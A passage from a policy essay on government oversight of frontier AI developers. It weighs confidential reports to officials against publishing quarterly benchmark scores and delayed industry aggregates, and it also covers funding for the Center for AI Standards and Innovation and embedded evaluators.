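Cotra doubts that confidential reports to officials, one half of the proposed arrangement, would work well alone. She argues that experts are still working out which indicators matter, so they need to discuss them openly. A small agency without enough technical staff might also be slow to recognize a warning, and people might not believe the agency when it raised the alarm. She compares this to governments trying to contain COVID-19 when nobody else could see the epidemiological data.

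More money would solve part of this problem. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which could pay for experts to interpret the reports. But the money wouldn't make the public more willing to accept strict measures based on secret evidence.

Publishing companies' internal benchmark scores every quarter, under their names, would give the public some information while the aggregates are delayed. Suppose one developer's score jumped in March. Officials could immediately check its confidential reports to see whether it had moved compute to automated research, and embedded evaluators could ask its staff what had changed. If the aggregates came out six months later, the public could see in the autumn whether spending had shifted across the industry.

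If officials wanted to restrict the company's research in April, they would have to justify the restriction before the aggregates appeared. Approved researchers could examine the same records and state publicly whether the records supported the decision, even if they could not publish the numbers. The embedded evaluators could also collect the data for the later aggregates, using the same definitions at every company. That would make the averages more comparable and give the publisher an independent check on each company's reports.
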